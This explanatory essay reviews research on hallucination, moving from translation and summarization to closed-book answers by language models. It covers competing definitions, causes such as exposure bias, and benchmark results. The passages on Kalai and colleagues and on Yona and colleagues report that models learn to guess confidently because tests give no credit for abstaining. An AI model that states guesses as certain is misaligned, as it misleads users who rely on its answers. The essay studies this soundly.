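# Whether research on hallucination in translation and summarization explains factual errors in language models

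## From translating a text to answering without one

In research on language technology, a hallucination is fluent text that a system produces without support. In psychology, the word means a perception with no external cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that the term was borrowed because both kinds of hallucination are hard to tell from the real thing. The survey defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which assumes that there is a source. This was true of the systems researchers first studied, which translated a sentence or summarized an article, so anyone with the original text could check the output against it.

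Language models such as ChatGPT also answer questions without a source text, and some of their answers are false. These errors are now called hallucinations too, but it is much less clear that the explanations researchers developed for translation and summarization apply to them. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how the older systems worked.

### How a system writes from a source

A neural translation system is a conditional model: it assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible output y, given a source x. The output is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model builds it one token at a time:

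p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Suppose x is a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday", and the system has produced "Michael went to the". The next word could be "hospital" or "beach" and still make sense in English; only the source shows that it should be "bookstore". After the first token, then, every factor in the product depends on both the source and the text so far. But the formula doesn't determine how much each of them counts, and a network that ignored x entirely could still write decent English.

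Developers train such a model on pairs of source and target texts, where a person usually wrote the target. They adjust the network's weights to make the target more probable. In a practice called teacher forcing, they supply the correct preceding tokens at every step, even where the model would have chosen others. When the model is in use, they have no correct text to supply, so it continues from its own output. It also cannot compare all possible outputs, so it usually relies on beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the most probable finished one it finds.

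The training objective rewards agreement with the human-written target and has no separate term for staying true to the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model can therefore give a reasonable probability to a summary that is inconsistent with its article.

### Translations that lose their source

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) gave the name "hallucinations" to translations "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers cite this work as Lee et al.) They found that they could provoke such translations almost at will by making a small change to the input.

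The researchers had the system translate a sentence and scored the result against a human translation. They used a modified form of BLEU, a standard score for the overlap of words and phrases between two texts, adjusted so that any shared words or word pairs would count. If the translation scored above 0.09, which they treated as at least passable, they inserted one extra token into the source sentence and had the system translate it again. They counted the second translation as a hallucination if it scored below 0.01 against the first, meaning that the two had practically no words in common.

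According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the paper, the researchers could produce a hallucination for 73% of the sentences in a German–English test set when the system took the most probable token at each step, and for 48% with beam search. They could do the same for about 15% with a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The researchers could try several hundred tokens in several positions for each sentence, so these percentages measure how easily somebody could break a system on purpose, not how often ordinary users would have met a hallucination.

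Hallucinations also occur with unaltered input. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, call these natural hallucinations. In one of their examples, the translation of a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". They call such fluent but unrelated output "detached". Their other main type is "oscillatory" output, in which the system repeats a phrase. For example, a sentence about a factory making 30 million pizzas becomes a repeated phrase about the United States.

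Translation researchers never fully agreed on what counts as a hallucination. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes multiple, overlapping definitions that make it hard to connect the findings of different papers. Still, most of the work that Ji and colleagues surveyed used the word only for translations completely disconnected from the source, not for ordinary mistranslations.

### Summaries that add to their source

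Summarization researchers define hallucination much more broadly. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support, even just a wrong first name. They allow paraphrases and sound inferences.

They randomly selected 500 articles from the test portion of XSum, a collection of some 227,000 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. Four systems summarized each article. Three trained annotators compared every machine summary, and the journalist's own, with the article and marked the words it didn't support. They classified each marked span as one of two types. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the document. For example, one system wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article mentioned Khan only as a likely candidate. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that the document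 does not contain, such as the first name in "Nigel Goldsmith" for the politician Zac Goldsmith.

Ji and colleagues later restated the two categories in terms that became standard. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. (Some more recent authors define "extrinsic" differently, in relation to a model's training data.) Ji and colleagues' definitions mostly agree with those of Maynez and colleagues. However, Maynez and colleagues counted a description of Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic, though they say the article merely fails to confirm it, which would make it extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition.

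The table gives their results as percentages of the 500 summaries. A summary counts toward a hallucination column only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common, and it can count toward both the intrinsic and the extrinsic column.

| Writer of the summary | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic, but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 2.2 |
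| Convolutional network | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 5.0 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 3.4 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 6.6 |
| BBC journalist | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | not assessed |

The bottom row is perhaps the most surprising, because the journalists "hallucinated" about as often as the machines. They did so because XSum uses an article's introductory sentence as its summary, and the writer of that sentence was free to use background knowledge. The machines differed in their intrinsic hallucinations, which they produced at more than twice the human rate.

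The last column comes from a second round, in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google to decide whether a hallucinated summary was nevertheless true. Across the four systems, only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations counted as true. The pretrained system, which was trained on a large body of general text before any summaries, did best, at roughly 10%. The study's design lowers these figures, because one false detail was enough for a whole summary to be judged false, and all three annotators had to agree that a summary was true.

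Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, counted in smaller units and got a very different result. They had BART, a newer pretrained model, summarize 800 XSum articles, and picked out the 2,838 entities (people, places, dates and numbers) in the summaries. About two thirds followed from the article. They set aside another 55 as intrinsic hallucinations, which left 862 entities with no basis in the article. Of these, 441 (51%) were true. In one example, the article mentions only a "Mr Juncker", and the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The count was strict, because entities that the annotators could neither confirm nor refute online counted as false.

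The two studies count additions differently, so their results conflict less than they appear to. A summary with one correct addition and one false one fails outright in the earlier study, while the later study counts each addition separately. The models also differed, and the papers do not show how much of the gap is due to that. Together, they establish that unsupported statements and false statements are different things, and that the ratio of one to the other depends heavily on the system and the counting method.

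Cao and colleagues also investigated where the true additions came from. They compared two models trained to fill in missing entities, one on XSum and the other on a different news collection. The XSum model assigned many of the true additions a high probability, while the other model assigned them a very low one, which suggests that the facts came from the summarization examples themselves. Information that a model stores in its weights during training is called parametric knowledge. It was a side issue in summarization, where it could be useful or a nuisance.

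### Four diagnoses

Four explanations for these errors recur in the research on translation and summarization. First, some training pairs have target texts that contain information missing from the source, a problem called corpus noise, and a model trained on them may learn to add unsupported information too. Second, the model may rely too little on the source and too much on the text it has generated so far. Third, the single most probable complete output, called the mode, may be unrepresentative of the other outputs to which the model assigns high probability, in which case searching for it is a mistake. Fourth, a model trained only on correct preceding text may do worse when it must continue from its own errors, a mismatch called exposure bias.

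Nothing prevents all four from being at work in the same system.

### Prompts with and without a document

Each system in these studies did one job, whereas a large language model does many. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traces this change to how developers train the model. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of general text, which is not arranged in pairs of source and target. It picks up grammar from this text, along with a great deal of information about the world. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and after that on human preferences between responses. The finished model will translate or summarize on request, and it will also answer questions about almost anything.

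The formula for p(y | x) still applies, with x now standing for the prompt, which is whatever the user and the developer have given the model. A prompt may include an article along with a request to summarize it, in which case x still contains a source text. But a prompt can also be just a question. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse. The model did not misread its input, since the question contained no information about the winner. Its answer had to come from parametric knowledge. Answering without a document or a search tool is called closed-book answering.

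The older research had no category that clearly fit closed-book answers. Maynez and colleagues contrasted summarization with open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, which they said requires a model to hallucinate. A closed-book answer resembles a story in that no source text determines its content, but the person asking wants the answer to be true, which nobody requires of a story.

Developers soon began to distinguish the two situations. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used "closed-domain" for hallucinations in which a model told to use only a given text adds something from elsewhere, and "open-domain" for confident false statements about the world that don't refer to a particular input. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain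 ones. Huang and colleagues instead use the terms "faithfulness" and "factuality" hallucinations, and their first category also includes cases where a model ignores the user's instructions or contradicts itself.

Two narrower terms are enough for most purposes. Context faithfulness means that a model's output agrees with the text in its prompt, and world factuality means that the output agrees with facts about the world, regardless of the prompt.

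*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which being faithful to the context conflicts with being true. A passage in the prompt states that water has a smell, and the user asks the model to answer from the passage. The model must either repeat the false claim or contradict the passage by answering that water is odorless, so no answer is both faithful and true. Which standard should take priority depends on what the user wants, and someone who wants a summary of a mistaken report needs it to include the mistake.

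Such conflicts can arise in practice, since many applications now look up documents and place them in the prompt before the model answers. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) identifies this as a setting where the supplied evidence may conflict with what the model learned in pretraining.

Even when nothing in the prompt is wrong, one model can be better than another at keeping to a text but worse at recalling facts. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 models separately on long answers that had to rest on a supplied document and on short factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the documents and 30.7% on the questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The two tests differ in format and difficulty, so we can conclude little from the gap between one model's two scores. It is harder for those differences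 to explain why Gemini did far better than o3 on the documents but far worse on the questions.

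## Three views of how far the earlier research carries over

Somebody who calls both a bad summary and a false answer from memory "hallucinations" could mean several things. The common-definition view is the weakest claim, that one definition fits both. The shared-causes view is the stronger claim that the same faults in training and generation produce both. Other researchers hold the separate-explanation view, that false answers about the world have different causes and need their own explanation. Few of these researchers would describe themselves as members of a camp, and some of their arguments fit more than one view.

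### One definition with different references

Liu and colleagues make the fullest case for a common definition, which they published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They start from an example in which a user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues think the two share a concept of hallucination and differ only over what to check the answer against. Unless researchers state what they checked against, a report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret.

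Their definition has four components:

- The reference world, W, is whatever counts as the truth for the task. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S contains the possible states of the world, H contains the possible histories of interaction (instructions, earlier dialogue and so on), and R contains rules for which states and histories can go together. In practice, W might be a document, a database or a chess program.
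- The view function, V(W, x), picks out a part of the reference world for a given input x.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which information wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function, T(x, c), uses W and P to label each claim c as true, false or unknown.

For an output y, let C(y) be the set of separate factual claims that a user can find in it. The output is a hallucination, relative to W and P, if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y). An output with any number of unknown claims but no false ones is therefore not a hallucination.

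Liu and colleagues apply this to several examples, including the closed-book question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and a summary of a news story about an invented company, TechCorp.

| | Summary | Closed-book question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An article: TechCorp's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and its chief executive attributed the shortfall to supply chain problems | Who won the prize? |
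| Output | TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and its chief executive praised its strong performance | Haruki Murakami won, for novels about alienation and surrealism |
| Reference world | The facts in the article, with a rule that the article is complete and authoritative | Real-world facts, with a rule that official records determine the winner |
| View | The whole article | Empty |
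| Conflict policy | The article overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the model's memory |
| True claims | Revenue was $2.1 billion | Murakami writes about alienation and surrealism |
| False claims | TechCorp beat expectations; the chief executive praised its performance | Murakami won |

Both outputs are hallucinations by the same test, although one model had all the relevant facts in front of it and the other had none. (The view function is a little slippery here. The formal definition makes it the part of the world that is relevant to the input, which would include the prize records. In the examples it means the part that the model can see, which is why it is empty in the second case.)

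The approach is most attractive when a computer program can serve as the reference world, because no human annotator has to decide what is true. In chess, for instance, a program that stores the position can generate questions about it and check any claim in the reply, such as a claim that White can capture Black's queen.

### How much the definition covers

Liu and colleagues believe that earlier definitions are special cases of theirs. For summarization, this claim depends almost entirely on the word "complete" in the table.

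Most of the hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues found were extrinsic. An extrinsic claim would most naturally be labeled "unknown", and an unknown claim is not a hallucination under the new definition. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, and the model receives a document stating that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues label the capital false but the population unknown, because the document doesn't mention it. An annotator who followed Maynez and colleagues would have marked both claims as hallucinations.

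The TechCorp example avoids this problem with a rule that the article is complete, so anything the article does not state or imply is false. Without that rule, one of the two claims labeled false may not be false, because a chief executive can blame supply chains for a shortfall and still praise the company's performance. Liu and colleagues say the claim about praise contradicts the article, but it looks more like an unsupported addition.

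The new definition would leave out most of what Maynez and colleagues measured if it didn't include the completeness rule. The rule lets it recover their results, but also makes true additions count as false. For example, "Jean-Claude" is the correct first name for the article's "Mr Juncker", but it is false in a world that contains only the article.

That consequence is less strange than it sounds, because Maynez and colleagues also measured support rather than truth. Liu and colleagues similarly describe the goal, in their discussion of limitations, as consistency with a stated reference, not absolute truth. But the completeness rule, which makes the older definition a special case, has no good counterpart in closed-book answering, because nobody can write down every fact about the world. Liu and colleagues concede this and suggest a limited, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia.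 If that snapshot counted as complete, though, every true claim missing from it would be a hallucination.

Some translation errors fit even less well. The "oscillatory" outputs that Raunak and colleagues described repeat a phrase, which may not assert anything. C(y) is then empty, and there are no claims to judge.

### Objections to a single definition

Liu and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence, since models answer when they should abstain. They agree that abstention helps, but point out that it doesn't correct a model's picture of the world. Suppose a model operating a web page has missed the "Submit" button. If it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, it may report that it is unsure how to proceed, but the task still fails. This is true, but it doesn't really answer the objection,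 because a model that reports it is unsure has not hallucinated by their own definition.

Another objection is that retrieval, which means looking up documents for the prompt, can solve the problem. In their terms, retrieval enlarges the view. They expect it to help when the answer is a fact that somebody has written down, but to help less when the model misreads the document or the answer requires inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

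Finally, a critic might say that a shared definition is of no use because summarizers, question-answering systems and web agents need different engineering. Liu and colleagues answer that a shared definition helps explain why a remedy works for one system and not another. For example, a model might become better at faithful summaries and worse at factual accuracy because the two tests use different reference worlds. This reply comes closest to addressing what carries over from the older research. But while the definition allows for the two scores to diverge, it gives no way to predict whether a particular change in training will raise both.

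The proposal's formal definition is also broader than its stated intent. Liu and colleagues want "hallucination" to cover only errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. They exclude bad planning and what they call incentive errors, in which a model is uncertain but its training has led it to sound confident anyway. Yet their formal definition refers only to the claims in the output, so a confident guess that turns out to be false is a hallucination, whatever led to it. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. The formal definition is more useful because an annotator can apply it without knowing what went on inside the model.

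### The same causes at work

The shared-causes view starts from the similarity between how language models and earlier translation systems generate text. A language model that answers from memory still produces one token at a time, and its developers still train it with teacher forcing. If these features caused errors in translation systems, we should expect them to cause errors in language models too, until somebody shows otherwise.

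In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the argument for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example responses. Developers use teacher forcing at this stage too, so the model never practises continuing from a mistake and never learns to recover from one. In use, its own small errors lead it toward texts unlike any in its training data, and the deviation grows with the length of the output. Shen and colleagues write that teacher forcing "blinds models to their own errors, leading to cascading hallucinations". They doubt that larger models and more data will fix this, and propose giving extra weight in training to tokens that bring faulty reasoning back on course. Their position paper draws on theory and on other people's experiments.

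*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence against the most natural alternative, that models err because they lack the relevant knowledge. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often defended a wrong answer with further false claims that they rejected when asked about them separately. Missing knowledge cannot explain those further claims. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to exposure bias, citing a translation study by Wang and Sennrich as a precedent, but call this only the "likely" cause. They could not test it directly because they could neither retrain the two models nor see their probabilities.

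Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur extend the argument to the remaining diagnoses in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of causes at every stage from data to deployment. They blame poor use of context, citing one study of translation and one of summarization, and low-quality data, with XSum among their examples. They also blame the way a system selects its output. For example, a system that always takes the most probable token might assign a historical figure the wrong occupation and then write a biography based on it.

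Such a survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because it assumes, without testing, that the explanations it cites from translation studies carry over to language models. Some of the citations are also loose. Lamba and colleagues cite Wang and Sennrich for the claim that vague questions raise the risk of false answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite them for errors that compound during translation.

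The term "exposure bias" has also begun to mean different things in different papers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the original sense. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the term for training and evaluation that reward complete responses over abstentions, which is a different theory. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a preference for existing inductive biases over new ones. Counting the papers that list exposure bias as a cause of hallucination would therefore overestimate how many agree.

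### A separate explanation for false answers

In the older research, the source text gave the system the information it needed and gave people a standard for judging the result. A closed-book question provides neither, which is the best reason to think that false answers need a separate explanation.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues focus on the missing information. They asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other things it learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to match the distribution of its training text will make some errors of this kind even if that text is error-free.

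Kalai and colleagues' proof does not depend on the model predicting one word after another, or on the Transformer design. They remark that, from a statistical perspective, writing one word at a time is no more significant for a model than speaking one word at a time is for a person. If they are right, models would make such errors even without exposure bias. They still list exposure bias among the causes that other researchers have proposed, and they accept that a particular architecture can introduce additional errors.

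Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They made this the main argument of a version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The theory in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is meant to cover prompts of every kind, including those that already contain the information needed for the answer. One of the paper's examples is an intrinsic hallucination, in which several models miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" although the word was in the prompt. The paper attributes this error to models poorly suited to the task, and notes that a related model, DeepSeek-R1, counts correctly by spelling the word out first. It explains errors about Kalai's birthday differently, as the result of an arbitrary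 fact that the model has not learned. If a user pasted his birth certificate into the prompt, the birthday would no longer be a missing fact, and any remaining error would need another explanation. Even under this general theory, then, context faithfulness and world factuality can fail for different reasons.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, set a narrower scope. They consider closed-book questions with clear answers, often about obscure matters, such as which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. They explicitly exclude contradictions of a source text. They distinguish the facts a model has stored from its ability to recognize which facts it has stored. They argue that models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, and conjecture that models' ability to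 recognize what they have stored may be inherently limited.

This makes them less optimistic than OpenAI, where Kalai works. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Yona and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have to withhold many right ones. They would prefer it to answer and express its doubt. They also propose redefining a hallucination as a confident error, so that a suitably hedged wrong answer would no longer count.

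Yona and colleagues' redefinition partly conflicts with the common-definition view. A model might answer "Murakami" without any qualification, even though it would give a different name each time someone asked about the Nobel Prize. Yona and colleagues would call this a clear hallucination. It is also one under Liu and colleagues' formal definition, but according to their discussion it would be an incentive error, which they exclude. The two groups disagree less about hedged answers, since Liu and colleagues also want annotators not to score "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true".

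Augenstein and colleagues, writing as researchers and fact-checkers, are more concerned with the missing standard. They too separate context faithfulness from world factuality. They argue that generative models "lack a concept of truth", so people have to supply the standard from outside. That standard also changes over time. They note that a chatbot trained before 2019 may have no information about COVID-19 and give wrong answers in a health crisis. This can happen without any fault in its data or its use of the prompt, because the world has changed since its training. The source sentence in a translation task doesn't change. Augenstein and colleagues call accurate reference data costly to maintain and regard the problem as unsolved. Their account explains why factual accuracy is hard to judge better than it explains why models get facts wrong, so the causal part of the separate-explanation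 view depends mainly on the other two papers.

### Which of these views can be true together

The common-definition view is about what to call a hallucination, and the shared-causes view is about how hallucinations arise. Either can be true without the other. Suppose the TechCorp error arose because the model relied too little on the article, and the Murakami error because the model had never learned who won. Each output would still contain a claim that is false relative to its reference world, so one definition would cover two errors with unrelated causes. Conversely, exposure bias might increase errors in both summaries and closed-book answers, and researchers could establish this while using separate words for the two problems. Liu and colleagues present their definition as complementary to explanations of how hallucinations arise.

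This independence holds only for the formal definition. If hallucination must come from a wrong internal picture of the world, the definition includes a theory of causes, and the findings of Zhang and colleagues count against that theory. The models they tested made false claims that the same models could identify as false in a separate conversation.

The common definition is also compatible with a separate explanation for factual errors. Kalai and colleagues note that their result holds both for plausible falsehoods and for statements with no basis in the training data, because they assume the training data contain no falsehoods.

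The main dispute is whether the causes are shared or factual errors in language models need a separate explanation. A model can lack some facts and also compound its own mistakes, so the dispute is mostly about how much each mechanism contributes. That question remains open, as does whether the answer differs between prompts with a document and prompts without one.

### Where the views part

Without a source document, people need something else to check an answer against. Liu and colleagues let test designers choose the reference, as long as they make the choice explicit, while Augenstein and colleagues want answers checked against facts about the world. HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025, instead uses the model's training data. By that standard, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data has not hallucinated.

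The views also suggest different expectations about how much cleaner training data would help. If noise in the data were the main cause of false answers, as it may be of unsupported summaries, cleaning the data should prevent most false answers. Kalai and colleagues agree that models reproduce errors in their data, but they expect many false answers to remain however clean the data is, because some facts appear too rarely for a model to learn them.

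Low source reliance is easy to apply to a prompt that includes a document. When the prompt is only a question, it is hard to say what source the model is relying on too little. For example, closer attention to the question about the Nobel Prize would not have produced Jon Fosse's name.

Even the surveys that favor shared causes disagree about which ways of choosing output tokens make hallucination more likely. Lamba and colleagues blame methods that stick to the most probable tokens. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* attributes a higher risk to random sampling that lets in improbable ones. If a model never learned somebody's birthday, neither its most probable date nor a randomly sampled one is likely to be right.

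Exposure bias can cause an error only after an earlier mistake in the same output, so it predicts that errors become more frequent as an output grows and mistakes accumulate. This could happen in a long biography, but the wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 were four digits long, with only the user's question before the first digit. A missing fact can cause an error even in the first token.

The last disagreement is about whether methods developed for one problem would work in practice on the other. If the causes are shared, a training method that makes summaries more faithful should often make closed-book answers more accurate, and a detector that relies on traces of those causes inside a model might work in both settings. If false answers have a separate explanation, a developer could train a model to follow documents closely without improving its answers about people's birthdays.

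## What an answer can be checked against when no document is given

Comparing bad summaries with false answers from memory requires some way to tell which answers from memory are wrong. Suppose a language model's training data ends in September 2023, and somebody asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place, without giving it a document or a search tool. It replies that the Games were in Tokyo in 2021. Paris hosted the next Games in 2024.

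An annotator could check the reply about Tokyo against the model's training data, facts about the world, the model's knowledge, or documents found by a search. It is acceptable by some of these standards and wrong by others.

### The training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for checking answers against the training data. They point out that judging truth requires an authority outside the model, and that people may disagree about which authority to use. A model's training data and prompt are the information it actually had. They therefore reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and treat factual errors as a separate problem. In their example, the Olympics question, "Tokyo" is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it agrees with training data that ends in September 2023. "Cape Town" would be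 a hallucination, because that city has never hosted the Games.

This standard required a new definition of "extrinsic". Ji and colleagues had called a hallucination extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. With no source, that description fits every answer, including the correct one. Bang and colleagues, including Ji, instead call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. They also widen "intrinsic" to cover output that the prompt does not support, as well as output that contradicts it. An invented first name in a summary, once a standard example of an extrinsic hallucination, can therefore count as intrinsic.

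Other papers also differ in how they use "extrinsic." *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) uses the newer sense but credits it to Ji and colleagues' survey, which defined the term in relation to a source. Yona and colleagues use it for output that is false about the world, which would include the Tokyo answer. Kalai and colleagues count output that contradicts either the training data or external reality. Two papers can therefore report rates of extrinsic hallucination that measure different things.

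Hajji and colleagues also consider the distinction between faithfulness and factuality misleading. In their example, a prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model responds with the true year, 1998. They say the distinction would make this response faithful because it is true. That follows only if each response gets a single verdict. An annotator who judges faithfulness to the context and factual accuracy separately would mark the response as true but unfaithful, which is how Hajji and colleagues want to describe it.

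Developers seldom publish their training data, so the HalluLens tests rely on substitutes. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have read Wikipedia, and they build two of their three tests from it:

- For PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes 5,000 questions with short answers, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. It writes new questions for each evaluation, which makes it harder for the test to leak into training data.
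- LongWiki consists of 250 requests for at least a paragraph of text. A language model splits each response into claims and looks for support in Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. A response fails if it treats the thing as real.

The table gives percentages for five of the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested, all of them from 2024. The first three columns of figures are for PreciseWikiQA.

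| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong, when it answered | Correct, out of all questions | LongWiki: claims supported | NonExistentRefusal: treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 86.4 |

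GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly, partly because it rarely declined to answer, but it also treated 42% of the invented things as real. Llama 3.1 405B declined more than half of the Wikipedia questions and treated only 7% of the invented things as real. But declining often does not guarantee declining the right questions. Claude 3 Sonnet declined about as many as Llama 3.1 405B and was wrong more than twice as often on the questions it answered.

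With these substitutes, the tests don't fully match the definition. A model that repeats a claim from some other website in its training data has not hallucinated by Bang and colleagues' definition, but PreciseWikiQA marks the answer wrong if it contradicts Wikipedia. The researchers also searched the web to confirm that their invented shops and products did not exist, which is a check against the world. The tests are still useful, but they measure agreement with Wikipedia and a search engine more than with any model's training data.

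Even a full copy of the training data would not settle every case, because the data contradicts itself. Bang and colleagues accept a claim if any part of the data supports it. An article from 2017 would describe the 2016 Rio de Janeiro Games as the latest, so both "Rio" and "Tokyo" would pass. A model that repeats a popular myth would pass too. Bang and colleagues accept this consequence and classify TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, partly because models learn the misconceptions from their data.

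They draw the line there because the two errors need different fixes. Training a model to decline when it is unsure could prevent the Cape Town answer, but would not teach it anything about the Olympics. Correcting the Tokyo answer requires newer information, which a search could supply.

### Facts about the world

Most people who ask about the Olympics want to hear about Paris and don't care what was in the model's training data. World factuality matches what they want, and by that standard the Tokyo answer is false.

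When no document is given, someone still has to supply the facts to check an answer against. Bang and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 405B's errors on TruthfulQA and found that some of the test's own reference answers were inaccurate. The Olympics question is also hard to check because "latest" depends on the date, which the prompt does not give. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their theory, which evaluates a response using only the prompt and the response itself. In their example, a user who asks about phones means landlines, but the model answers about cellphones.

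An annotator who uses this standard also faults a model for missing facts that were not in its training data. No text from before September 2023 could report on the Paris Games, though it could say that Paris was due to host them, so a model that was also given the current date might infer the answer. Users may not care why an answer is false, since the harm can be the same. A developer should care whether a false answer is out of date, like "Tokyo", or invented, like "Cape Town".

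### The model's own knowledge

A model can fail to retain a fact that was in its training data. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, declined to answer 83% of the Wikipedia questions. Bang and colleagues call these "false refusals" because the facts were presumably in its training data. But the model was wrong on almost half of the questions it did answer, so it may well have been unable to answer many of the others correctly.

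Yona and colleagues propose comparing a model's words with what the model has retained. They call their standard faithful uncertainty, though this kind of faithfulness has nothing to do with a source text. It requires the wording of an answer to match how consistently the model would give that answer. To measure consistency, they have the model respond to the same question k times. Their confidence score for an answer A is the share of responses that do not contradict it:

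conf(A) = 1 − (number of responses that contradict A) / k

They also use another language model to estimate the answer's decisiveness, dec(A), which is the probability that a reader would assign to A from the wording alone. A response's faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between dec(A) and conf(A) across its claims.

Suppose the model names Tokyo in nine responses out of ten and Rio in the other, so its confidence in Tokyo is 0.9. If it states flatly that the latest Games were in Tokyo, a reader might take it to be 95% certain. The gap between the two is 0.05, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.95, almost the maximum, even though the answer is false. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them. By their definition, these confident errors are still hallucinations. If the model had named Tokyo in only five responses out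 of ten, the same flat statement would score 0.55, and "I think it was Tokyo, but I'm not sure" would score better.

Current models do poorly by this measure. When every level of confidence is weighted equally, the best models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

Yona and colleagues argue against having a model decline to answer whenever it is unsure. Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so nobody could use its confidence to pick out the errors.

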